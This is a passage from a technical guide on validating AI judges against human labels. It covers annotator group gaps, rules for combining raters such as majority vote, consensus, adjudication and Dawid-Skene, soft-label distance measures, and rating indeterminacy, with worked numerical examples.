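If a gap remains after the controls, the judge reproduces one group's labels better than another's on that material. The judge is not at fault if the group it matches less well is wrong about a fact or has misread a written policy. But when the labels record how offensive people find a text, no group's answer can correct another's, and a lower score means that the judge represents that group less well.

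A judge that agrees equally often with each group may still not be neutral. It could be too lenient by one group's standard and too strict by another's. It could also differ from every group in the same way, as GPT-4 did when it accepted advice that most DICES raters thought unsafe.

A gap between groups of annotators affects the agreement that a developer reports, even when the cause of the gap is uncertain. Suppose a judge matches 80% of group A's labels. The table shows its average agreement with individual raters if it matches 60% or 75% of group B's labels.

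| Rater pool | Judge matches 60% of B's labels | Judge matches 75% of B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 20% B | 76% | 79% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 70% | 77.5% |
| 20% A, 80% B | 64% | 76% |

Recruitment alone can move the result by 12 points if the gap is 20 percentage points, but by only three if the gap is five points, which is closer to what Brown and colleagues found. Group B may have even less influence if the developer uses majority-vote labels, because a small minority rarely decides the vote.

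A developer who knows which people the judge will affect can weight each group's agreement by its share of that population. If half of a chatbot's users belong to group B but only a fifth of the raters do, reweighting lowers the figure in the first column from 76% to 70%. Reweighting requires enough raters from group B to estimate its agreement reliably. With only two or three, the result would mostly reflect their individual opinions.

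## Combining several raters into one reference label

Reweighting by group requires keeping each rater's labels separate. Most validations instead combine the labels for each item into one reference label before scoring the judge, and the rule for combining them can change the score a good deal. Suppose two raters pass an answer and a third fails it. A majority vote passes the answer, while a rule that requires every rater to approve fails it. If the judge only has to match one rater, either verdict counts as correct.

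### Majority vote

A majority vote gives each rater's label equal weight and returns the most common one. It requires no information about which raters are reliable, but it fails on items where most raters miss the same error.

A majority vote can be ambiguous when there are more than two options. If four raters compare two answers and vote A, A, B and tie, A has the most votes but not more than half. One researcher might record A and another a tie, so a validation report should state which rule it used. A hard label also hides the margin, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites kappas of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, and 0.46 for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech labels. With agreement this low, many majorities are probably narrow.

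Groups with few members in the rater pool rarely decide the vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger crowdworkers. If older adults make up 10% of a pool and five raters chosen at random label each item, about 41% of items will have at least one older rater, but fewer than 1% will have a majority of older raters.

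Majority voting is most misleading when the minority knows something the others don't. If the question is whether a joke would hurt the people it is about, and four outsiders outvote one member of that group, the label records only the outsiders' guess. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig et al., 2023) models the disagreement among annotators on subjective tasks instead of taking the majority's label as the truth. *Dealing with Disagreements* also keeps the disagreement, by training a model to predict several annotators' labels as separate tasks. A lone dissenter may still have misread the item, so finding out whether others in the group share the reaction requires asking more of them.

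### Strict consensus

Under strict consensus, an item gets a particular label only if every rater chose it, and otherwise gets the opposite label. The rule suits cases where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, if a missed overdose could kill someone, it makes sense to pass an answer only when all the physicians pass it. However, one careless or unusually strict rater can then fail a good answer, and adding raters makes this more likely.

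*Tiny Moves*, the paper on refining scientific hypotheses, used strict consensus between two biologists. In one task, raters checked whether an error planted in a description of a biological pathway was still there after an AI system had tried to repair it. Krippendorff's alpha on the 20 items was 1.0 between the judge and the second expert, but 0.9 between the judge and the first expert, between the two experts, and between the judge and the consensus. These figures imply that the experts disagreed on one item. On that item, the second expert and the judge found an error, the first expert did not, and the consensus label matched the first expert's. The judge's answer therefore counted as wrong, although it agreed with one of two equally qualified experts.

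The paper's second task was to check whether a description included the right molecules and reactions. A label of 1 meant that a requirement was met, whereas in the first task it meant that an error was present. In both tasks, the paper defines the consensus as 1 only when both experts gave a 1. The reference is therefore lenient in the first task, where both experts must find the error, and strict in the second, where both must confirm that the requirement was met. The judge's alpha on whether the reaction's products were correct was 0.35 with one expert, 0.56 with the other and 0.49 with the consensus.

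### Adjudication

Adjudication by a senior rater or by discussion, unlike a vote, can bring in new evidence, such as a drug reference that neither original rater had consulted.

A senior rater who sees only the disagreements cannot correct errors that everyone made. Suppose two raters are each right on 90% of items and the adjudicator is right on 95% of the disputed ones. If the raters err independently, they are both right on 81% of items and disagree on 18%, so the final labels are about 98% accurate. If instead they make the same mistake on 5% of items, the final labels are 94.5% accurate, and even a perfect adjudicator could raise that only to 95%. (Developers sometimes have people review the items on which the judge and a rater differ, which raises further problems because the judge then helps decide which human labels can change.)

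Discussion can show why people disagreed. *Tiny Moves* reviewed its second task with the two experts and traced much of the variation to two causes. The experts were stricter than the judge about references to short-lived protein complexes, and the judge was stricter when a description named one member of a protein family instead of the whole family. A vote would have produced a label without revealing these differences, which clearer instructions could settle. But in a discussion, a confident or senior rater may also talk a colleague out of a correct label. Raters should therefore record their own labels before they talk. Those labels are also needed to calculate a human-human baseline and to count how many labels the discussion changed.

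When the errors a judge must find are rare, a few of these decisions can greatly change its measured performance. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), four annotators settled by discussion which AI-written summaries contained false medical claims, and found ten among 100 summaries of patients' questions. The automatic detector's reported accuracy of 93%, with no false alarms, implies that it caught three of the ten. (The paper's sensitivity of 65% averages this 30% with the detector's 100% on the other summaries.) If the annotators had judged one of those three acceptable, the detector would have caught two of nine, or 22%.

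### The Dawid-Skene model

A latent-truth model gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979. Its input is a record of which rater gave which label to which item, with no correct answers supplied. For each item, it estimates the probability that each possible label is correct. It also estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which shows how often the rater gives each label when the correct label is "good" and when it is "bad".

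Let πⱼ be the share of items whose correct label is j, and let θᵣ(j, k) be the probability that rater r gives label k when the correct label is j. If yᵢᵣ is the label that rater r gave item i, the likelihood of all the observed labels is:

L(π, θ) = ∏ᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ ∏ᵣ θᵣ(j, yᵢᵣ)

For each possible correct label of an item, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the labels the raters gave, then adds up the products. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the correct label.

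The correct labels would be easy to estimate if the error rates were known, and the error rates would be easy to estimate if the correct labels were known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two, usually starting from each item's vote shares:

1. **Expectation step.** Using the current error rates, calculate the probability that each item's correct label is j:

   Tᵢ(j) = πⱼ ∏ᵣ θᵣ(j, yᵢᵣ) / Σₗ πₗ ∏ᵣ θᵣ(l, yᵢᵣ)

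2. **Maximisation step.** Treat these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimate the rates. The new πⱼ is the average of Tᵢ(j) over all items. The new θᵣ(j, k) is the sum of Tᵢ(j) over the items that rater r labelled k, divided by its sum over all the items that r labelled.

The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The starting point matters because swapping the meanings of "good" and "bad" throughout leaves the likelihood unchanged, and because the algorithm can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the highest one.

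Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone rates it. Two lenient raters each pass 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, while a strict rater passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The lenient raters pass the answer and the strict rater fails it.

- If the answer is good, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.
- If the answer is bad, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324.

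The probability that the answer is bad is therefore 0.324 / (0.081 + 0.324), or 80%, although the majority called it good. A pass from a lenient rater is weak evidence because it is only 1.5 times as likely for a good answer as for a bad one. A fail from the strict rater is nine times as likely for a bad answer as for a good one. The result also depends on the prior odds. If 80% of the answers in the set were good, the same votes would make the probability of a bad answer 50%.

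### When raters share their errors

The calculation above took the error rates as given, but the model normally has to estimate them from how often raters agree. Those estimates go wrong if the lenient raters make the same mistakes. In an extreme example, half the answers are good and the model has no correct labels to work from. The two lenient raters have the same pass rates as before but always agree with each other, perhaps because both judge only fluency.

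When two lenient raters never disagree with each other but a strict rater sometimes disagrees with them, the Dawid-Skene solution with the highest likelihood takes the lenient raters' shared label as the truth and treats the strict rater's disagreements as errors. This happens because the model assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it can explain the lenient raters' perfect agreement only if neither of them makes any errors.

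| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Each lenient rater | 65% | 100% |
| Strict rater | 90% | 62% |

Under the fitted model, an answer with the votes pass, pass and fail is now certain to be good. The true probability that it is bad is about 86%, slightly higher than before because the second lenient pass adds no information. A developer who used these reference labels would reward a judge for copying the lenient raters and penalise one that caught the errors.

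The developer could not detect this problem from the model's fit. With three raters and two labels, the model has seven unknowns, and the eight possible voting patterns supply only seven independent frequencies, so the model can match the data perfectly even though its assumption is false. More raters would make some violations of the assumption detectable, and raters who share only some errors would distort the result less. The most direct remedy is to include items whose correct labels are known independently of the vote. On 50 answers already known to be bad, the strict rater would mark about 45 as failing and each lenient rater about 20, which would show whose labels to trust.

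*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha et al., 2025) compared the Dawid-Skene model with majority voting on three datasets, using language models as the raters. Dawid-Skene was more accurate in all six main comparisons, but only by 0.03 to 0.78 percentage points. The largest gain came with smaller language models on Chatbot Arena, where some raters tended to prefer whichever response came first. When the researchers corrected for this by showing each pair in both orders, the gain fell to 0.14 points. Dawid-Skene therefore seems to have helped there mostly by giving less weight to raters with an obvious bias. The language models also sometimes made correlated errors, a problem the paper leaves to future work. These results may not carry over to human raters, whose reliability could vary more.

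### What MACE and GLAD add

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Gienapp and colleagues used to remove weak crowdworkers, assumes that a rater does one of two things on each item. With probability c, the rater's competence, they give the correct label. Otherwise they ignore the item and pick a label according to habit:

P(rater gives k | correct label is j) = c × [k = j] + (1 − c) × h(k)

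The term [k = j] is 1 when the label is correct and 0 otherwise, and h(k) is how often the rater picks k out of habit. The lenient raters in the example have a competence of 0.3 and pass about 86% of the items they ignore. The strict rater has a competence of 0.8. With two labels, MACE can reproduce the Dawid-Skene error rates of any rater who does better than chance. Its main advantage is on longer scales. On a five-point scale, MACE estimates only five numbers per rater, compared with 20 for Dawid-Skene, which helps when each crowdworker has labelled few items.

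GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) takes into account that some items are harder than others. In its basic form for two labels, the probability that rater r labels item i correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵣβᵢ))

Here αᵣ is the rater's ability, and βᵢ is a positive number that is larger for easier items. On a very hard item, βᵢ is close to zero and everyone has about a 50% chance of being right, so a mistake is weak evidence of low ability. However, a single ability score cannot separate leniency from strictness. If we used only each rater's overall accuracy in the example (65% for the lenient raters and 90% for the strict one), the probability that the answer is bad would be 72% instead of 80%.

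Neither MACE nor GLAD solves the problem of shared errors. MACE still assumes that raters make errors independently. GLAD allows an item to be hard for everyone, but it can't represent an item that most competent raters get wrong, because difficulty lowers their accuracy only to 50%.

All three models also assume that each item has a correct label. *Dealing with Disagreements* objects that such methods treat dissenting annotators as mistaken or untrustworthy. When the labels record preferences, the model will score a rater with unusual tastes as incompetent and give their opinion less weight than a simple vote would. Latent-truth models are therefore better suited to factual labels than to preferences.

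### One judge, two scores

The rule for combining raters can change a judge's score substantially. In their 2026 review of AI judges in healthcare, Li and colleagues mention a judge that scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. Both figures come from the study in which Chen and colleagues also tested the detection of false medical claims.

Four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, each with one by Llama-2-70B and one by GPT-3.5, and could choose either summary or a tie. The judge, GPT-4-turbo, compared each pair in both orders, and its verdict was a tie unless it chose the same summary both times. The experts' combined verdict was also a tie when two preferred one summary and two preferred the other.

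The judge matched at least one expert on 83.06% of pairs, averaged over five datasets. For the majority label, the paper prints the average of the same five figures as 51.00% in one place and 51.60% in another. The correct average is 51.60%, so the review's 0.51 should be 0.52. The reported percentages and error analysis are enough to reconstruct how the two scores relate:

| | Judge matches at least one expert | Judge matches no expert | Total |
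|---|---|---|---|
| Judge matches majority label | 115 | 12 | 127 |
| Judge differs from majority label | 89 | 30 | 119 |
| Total | 204 | 42 | 246 |

Most of the gap comes from the 89 pairs on which the judge agreed with at least one expert but not with the majority label. On 12 other pairs, the judge matched the majority label but none of the experts. The experts had split two against two, which made the label a tie, and the judge had also called a tie.

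Requiring a judge to match at least one expert is an easy test. Adding another expert can never lower the score, and if the experts' votes on a pair cover all three options, the judge cannot fail. Assuming all four experts voted on every pair, their reported agreement rates imply that random guessing would match at least one of them between 60% and 76% of the time. The judge agreed with individual experts only 37% to 51% of the time.

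The majority score is not impressive either. According to the paper's win rates, the experts' combined verdict was a tie on 119 pairs, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have matched it 48% of the time and beaten GPT-4 on two of the five datasets. The judge also agreed with the majority more often on pairs where its preference changed with the order of the summaries (63%) than on the rest (49%). Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge drew on different human perspectives when the summaries were equally good. A simpler explanation is that the procedure turned both the judge's inconsistency and the experts' splits into ties, then counted them as agreement.

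Cohen's kappa between the judge and the majority label works out to about 0.24. The average kappa between two experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 depending on the dataset, and all four experts agreed on only 19% of pairs. Compared with the experts' agreement, the judge did about as well as could be expected, but that agreement was too low for either score to show that the judge was reliable.

The choice of rule also makes it harder to compare rater pools in the same study. On three datasets, GPT-4 agreed with non-experts 64% of the time and with experts 51% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's training, which probably relied on feedback from non-experts. But the two non-experts discussed each pair and decided jointly, while the experts voted separately, so some of the 13-point gap may come from how the labels were combined.

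In the review by Li and colleagues, agreement rates from 13 healthcare studies range from 0.66 to 0.96. In the summary study, changing the rule for combining raters moved one judge's score by 31 percentage points, slightly more than that range. Agreement rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless they used the same rule. A developer should also choose the rule before seeing the judge's results, to avoid the temptation to report whichever score looks best.

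### Dropping disputed items

Some researchers avoid choosing a rule by removing the items on which raters disagreed. A reasonable argument for this is that if the reference label on a disputed item is close to a coin toss, even an excellent judge will match it only about half the time, so including the item understates the judge's quality.

The remaining items are easier than the ones the judge will grade in use, though. Suppose raters agree on 80 of 100 answers, and the judge matches 76 of those 80 labels but only 10 of the 20 adjudicated labels for the rest. Its agreement is 86% on the full set and 95% without the disputed answers. Dropping them also raises the human-human baseline, so the reference looks more reliable. In the medical study, requiring experts to be unanimous would have meant discarding about four-fifths of the pairs.

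Dropping ties can make a judge and its raters appear to agree more than they do. When Chen and colleagues left out ties, Llama-2's average win rate over GPT-3.5 was 65.9% according to the judge and 68.3% according to the experts, although the two had reached the same verdict on only about half the pairs. On one dataset they favoured different models, with Llama-2 winning about 60% of the time according to the judge and 44% according to the experts.

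Discarding items on which raters disagree does the most harm when it removes errors that only some raters notice. Suppose two physicians review ten answers that each contain a dangerous dose, and each physician independently notices 80% of such errors. On average, both will fail 6.4 of the answers, they will disagree on 3.2, and both will pass 0.4. Discarding the disagreements removes about a third of the dangerous answers and keeps the ones with the most obvious errors, so a judge that catches only obvious errors would look safer than it is. If the raters disagree because they belong to different groups, discarding the disputed items also hides the minority's objections more thoroughly than a majority vote would, because the items no longer appear in the results.

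It is better to keep every item and report the judge's agreement separately for unanimous and disputed ones. Low agreement on disputed items may be due to poor labels, a poor judge or both, and an adjudicator with outside evidence can check a sample to find out. Publishing each rater's original labels lets other researchers combine them by a different rule or use soft labels.

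## Comparing a judge with the spread of human labels

A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the soft label is 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". Checking a judge against soft labels requires a distribution from the judge and a measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

Researchers argued for keeping the spread of human labels long before AI judges became common. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty did so in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) cites their paper for the idea that disagreement among attentive people can reveal ambiguity in a text or task. In 2022, Barbara Plank named such disagreement "human label variation" and argued that it reflects real differences in interpretation.

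### Why raters disagree

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty in human labels: random error, ambiguity in the task, and differences in perception. Suppose ten people rate the comment "you people are sick". One may press the wrong button. Some may be unable to tell whether the writer was disgusted or impressed. Others may agree that it is an insult but disagree about whether so mild an insult is toxic. (Raters who find both answers reasonable but must pick one also add to the spread, a problem that Guerdan and colleagues study.)

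A six-to-four split can come from slips, ambiguous instructions or different views, and the split alone doesn't show which. A judge should not reproduce slips, and the developer can often rewrite ambiguous instructions. Nakamura and colleagues had three people classify texts by whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics, then do it again with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Outsiders might have improved less, because the three were the paper's authors and had written the new rules themselves. However, several language models also came to agree with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Disagreement that remains after clear instructions and careful reading is better evidence that people hold different views.

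### Measuring the distance

Let pₖ be the share of raters who chose option k, qₖ the judge's probability for that option, and K the number of options. Four common measures are:

- Cross-entropy: H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ qₖ
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / qₖ)
- Jensen-Shannon divergence: JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2
- Mean squared error: MSE(p, q) = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

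Researchers then average the result over all items. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the human labels, so both measures put judges in the same order when the judges are scored on the same items. Both become infinite if the judge gives zero probability to an answer that even one rater chose. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

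Suppose judge A always calls the six-to-four comment toxic and judge B does so 45% of the time.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent verdict matches the majority | Yes | No |
| Squared error on "toxic" | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy (0.97 at best) | Infinite | 1.04 |
| KL divergence | Infinite | 0.07 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Judge A's squared error is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, and judge B's is (0.6 − 0.45)², or about 0.02. B is more useful if the developer wants to know how many readers would object, but A is more useful if a moderator has to keep or delete the comment according to majority opinion, because B would usually keep a comment that most raters called toxic.

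A judge that gave every comment a 50% chance of being toxic would beat both on this item, with a squared error of 0.01. On a comment that all ten raters call toxic, its error would be 0.25 and judge A's would be zero. A validation set should therefore include items on which people agree, and developers should report the score of a constant guess.

### Obtaining a judge's distribution

The simplest way to get a spread of labels from a judge is to ask it the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count the answers. The answers may vary little even when people disagree. Elangovan and colleagues collected 20 labels per item from Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a dataset in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the items that divided people most, alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.04 among the human raters and 0.93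 among the judge's repeated labels.

Making a judge's output more random brings it only a little closer to the spread of human labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between Claude Haiku 4.5's emotion labels and people's fell from 0.624 to 0.576. They caution that random sampling from one model and disagreement between people are different phenomena.

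A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can read the judge's score distribution from a single run, because the model assigns a probability to each possible score before writing one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used these probabilities to compare pairs of MT-Bench answers that GPT-4o had scored separately. When they compared the average score from each distribution instead of the most likely one, the squared error against the average human vote fell from 0.145 to 0.097.

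Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score removes much of this information. In the same experiments, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on MT-Bench was 0.116 of the scale's length without an explanation and 0.041 with one. After the model has argued for a score, it gives that score most of the probability.

The judge can also state a percentage, such as the share of people who would call a comment toxic. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared stated percentages with ten repeated samples in 120 settings that varied the model, the prompt and the dataset. Stated percentages were closer to the human shares in 92.5% of settings on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% on highly disputed ones. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label.

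The comparison somewhat favours stated percentages, because the sampling prompt called for the most likely human label. A model that correctly estimates that 60% of people would say "toxic" should answer "toxic" all ten times.

Sampling and token probabilities normally measure the model's uncertainty about its own answer, whereas a stated percentage is a forecast about other people. A judge could label a joke harmless with certainty and still forecast that 40% of readers would call it toxic. A developer who plans to use the judge's verdicts therefore can't validate them by showing that its forecasts are accurate.

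### How split labels distort agreement

On ordinary agreement measures, disagreement among raters can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues sorted MNLI items by how many of five raters had chosen the majority label. They then compared the alpha among the raters with the alpha between the human majority label and the majority of the judge's repeated labels.

| MNLI items | Alpha, human with human | Alpha, judge with human majority | Raw agreement, judge with human majority |
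|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five raters agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer than four agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The second row shows that the judge contradicted the human label on about 11% of the items where all five people agreed. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the figure was about 20%. The human label is most trustworthy on these items, so these disagreements are the most likely to be the judge's mistakes. A developer who looked only at the first row might conclude that the judge was as good as a human rater.

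The reversal in the lower rows is much weaker evidence about the judge. Sorting items by human agreement guarantees that the human alpha will be 1.00 in one group and low in another. The judge is also compared with the majority label, which is steadier than the individual raters' labels used to calculate the human figure. Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that when many items are disputed, even random labels can appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but a coin toss always matches one of them, so it agrees with the pair half the time.

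For ratings that depend on perception, the paper proposes a binned Jensen-Shannon divergence. The analyst groups items by their median human rating (or their majority label), pools all the human ratings in each group, and compares them with the judge's pooled ratings. If group r contains nᵣ of the n items, the score is:

JSD(binned) = Σᵣ (nᵣ / n) × JSD(human ratings in group r, judge ratings in group r)

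Pooling makes the measure usable with only three raters per item, but errors on individual items can cancel out within a group and go unnoticed. Plotting the groups revealed a fault that a correlation would not have shown. When Mistral Large v2 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

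### The Learning With Disagreements shared task

Since 2021, researchers have run a competition called Learning With Disagreements, in which teams predict the spread of human labels on the same datasets. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second edition, which used only subjective tasks. Its organisers considered training on combined labels "obviously inappropriate" for such tasks. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions.

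Earlier editions scored predictions by cross-entropy. The organisers replaced it after a 2024 paper led by one of them, Giulia Rizzi, showed that cross-entropy could behave counterintuitively. For unordered labels they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions. For rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far along the scale probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Lower scores are better, but scores can't be compared across datasets.

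| Task | Possible labels | Best system | Same distribution for every item | Random prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Yes or no | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Paraphrase | −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Inference | Three labels | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

With two labels, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means the predicted share was wrong by about 21 percentage points on average. A baseline that ignored the text and gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data was wrong by about 26 points, so the best irony system was only about five points better. In a second contest, teams predicted each annotator's own label. On irony, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label.

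The gains on paraphrase and inference were much larger, but the same four annotators labelled every item in each dataset and explained their choices in writing. The best systems at predicting individual labels used those explanations, which an AI judge would not normally have. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model its developers trained on more than 40 datasets with high disagreement and then on the competition's own labels. Its input also included examples of each annotator's past labels. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether any system could predict the spread in a new rater pool.

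### Disagreement without special training

Most AI judges have not been trained on a particular group's labels. Ni and colleagues asked such models for a percentage, then correlated the variance it implied with the variance of the human labels. The table gives the best result for each dataset across five model sizes and several prompts. DeBERTa is a much smaller model that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels.

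| Dataset | Best language model | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The helpfulness row is closest to what most AI judges do, and a correlation of 0.23 is too weak to reliably identify which answers people will disagree about.

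Ni and colleagues also tested 200 items per dataset where between a third and half of the raters disagreed with the majority. Always guessing an even split would have been wrong by at most 17 percentage points on any item. The language models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and method. The models were not told that the items had been chosen for disagreement, but their estimates favoured one answer too strongly.

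Reasoning models did worse on these disputed items than comparable models without reasoning training, beating them in only 18% of comparisons. The reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, were trained to reason through problems with a single checkable answer. In a sample of cases where the two kinds of model differed, most of the reasoning models' responses relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

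These models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones had similar difficulty in 2026. Inoshita and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models with people on 2,000 Reddit comments, using 28 emotion labels. The models' uncertainty correlated with human uncertainty at 0.20 to 0.24, while a small model trained on the dataset reached 0.47.

The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.45 to 0.59 for the four models and 0.30 for the trained model. Even where all the raters agreed, the divergence was 0.31 to 0.56 for the four models and 0.10 for the trained model. Much of the gap therefore came from choosing different labels for clear cases, rather than from failing to reflect disagreement among raters. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) found that every model it tested came closer to the human distribution when judging what follows from a text than from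 an image.

Disagreement among models may be a better signal of human disagreement than one model's uncertainty. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models and three human coders the same texts from 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement among the models as 2s(1 − s), where s is the share of models that gave a positive label. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, it averaged 0.075 when the coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

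A developer could use a split among models to choose texts for human review. The split would still underestimate how evenly people are divided, because a score of 0.25 corresponds to roughly 11 models against two.

### Small samples and how many raters are needed

One objection to soft labels is that a few raters give a poor estimate of what people in general think. If the true share of people who would choose a label is p and m raters label the item independently, the expected squared error of the observed share is p(1 − p)/m. For a true share of 60%, the typical error is about 28 percentage points with three raters, 15 with ten and 5 with 100.

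Judge B's squared error of 0.02 is about what random variation among ten raters would produce on its own, which affects the comparison with judge A. If exactly 45% of the public would call the comment toxic, six or more of ten randomly chosen people would still do so about 26% of the time. The split in judge B's verdicts could therefore match the public's exactly, including which verdict is more common.

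The answer is that validation usually depends on an average over many items, where much of the noise cancels. The expected squared error against the observed share is:

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)/m

The second term is the same for every judge, so it cancels out when a developer compares two judges on the same items. With enough items, even one rater per item can show which judge is closer to the human distribution.

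This does not hold for every measure. Suppose the true share of "toxic" labels is 60% and each item has one rater. A judge that labels every item "toxic" has an expected absolute error of 0.40, while a judge that gives the correct share has an expected error of 0.48. With five raters per item, the second judge's expected error falls to 0.17, while the first's stays at 0.40.

The developer can estimate a judge's average distance from the population by subtracting s(1 − s)/(m − 1) from each squared error, where s is now the observed share of raters. This requires at least two raters per item. With six votes out of ten, the correction is about 0.027, which leaves 0.133 for judge A and slightly less than zero for judge B. A negative value for one item can't be interpreted as a distance, but the average over many items is an unbiased estimate.

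A claim about a single item requires far more people. If about 60% of raters would choose a label, estimating that share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 92 raters. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item and takes its items partly from MNLI and SNLI items with low agreement. At the Gienapp study's rate of about six cents a label, 100 labels would cost $6 per item, so developers could afford this only for a small part of a validation set.

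Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for collecting more human labels. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, combined 32 models' answers and compared them with the human distributions on three ChaosNLI tasks. The panel's squared error equalled the expected error of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels per item. If further judges made similarly correlated errors, even an unlimited number would match only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 human labels. Four raters per item would therefore estimate the spread at least about as well as any number of such judges.

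### Noise that looks like perspective

Recruiting more raters does not remove the effect of careless mistakes. If every rater presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the labels for an item on which everyone really agrees will approach a 90% to 10% split as more people label it. A judge that always gave the intended answer would then have a squared error of 0.01, while one that reproduced the mistakes would have an error of zero. The first judge's error is small here, but it rises to 0.09 if raters press the wrong button 30% of the time.

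Several results suggest that carelessness does not explain most disagreement. If labelers' mistakes were random and unrelated to the text, a model could not predict them from the text, yet DeBERTa's predictions of label variance correlated at 0.55 with the actual variance on hate speech. Nakamura and colleagues also had 165 crowdworkers label some of the political texts, and the workers disagreed more on the texts that the three coders had disagreed on. But people may make more careless mistakes on difficult texts, so disagreement in both groups shows that a text is hard, but not that its readers hold different views.

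VariErr, the dataset behind the shared task's inference contest, offers a more direct check on whether a label is a mistake or a defensible reading. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations, one for each label. In a second round, all four judged whether each explanation supported its label. A label was probably a mistake if they rejected its explanation. If they accepted explanations for two different labels on the same item, both readings are probably defensible.

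A developer could do the same for just the disputed items in a validation set, removing a label only if the rater who gave it withdraws it. If the other raters could remove it, the majority would again decide which labels count.

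## Items with more than one reasonable rating

One rater can also find two labels reasonable for the same item, which Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy. Someone unsure how to read the comment "you people are sick" may think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible. If the form accepts only one label, the rater has to pick, and the form doesn't record the other. Indeterminacy can come from missing context, a vaguely defined property, or disagreement about what the property means. People and AI judges may choose different labels in such cases, so a judge that interprets every item as people do can still seem to disagree with them.

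### Forced choice and response sets

Forced choice requires the rater to pick exactly one option. A response set contains every option the rater considers reasonable, so a Yes-or-No question has three possible response sets: only Yes, only No, or both. Guerdan and colleagues gave the judges both formats in their toxicity task. One prompt asked for "the ONE option that best applies" and the other for "ALL options that could reasonably apply".

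Suppose 30% of raters consider only Yes reasonable, 30% only No, and 40% both. A judge asked the same question many times gives these response sets in the same proportions. But when both answers are considered reasonable and only one is allowed, the raters choose No and the judge chooses Yes.

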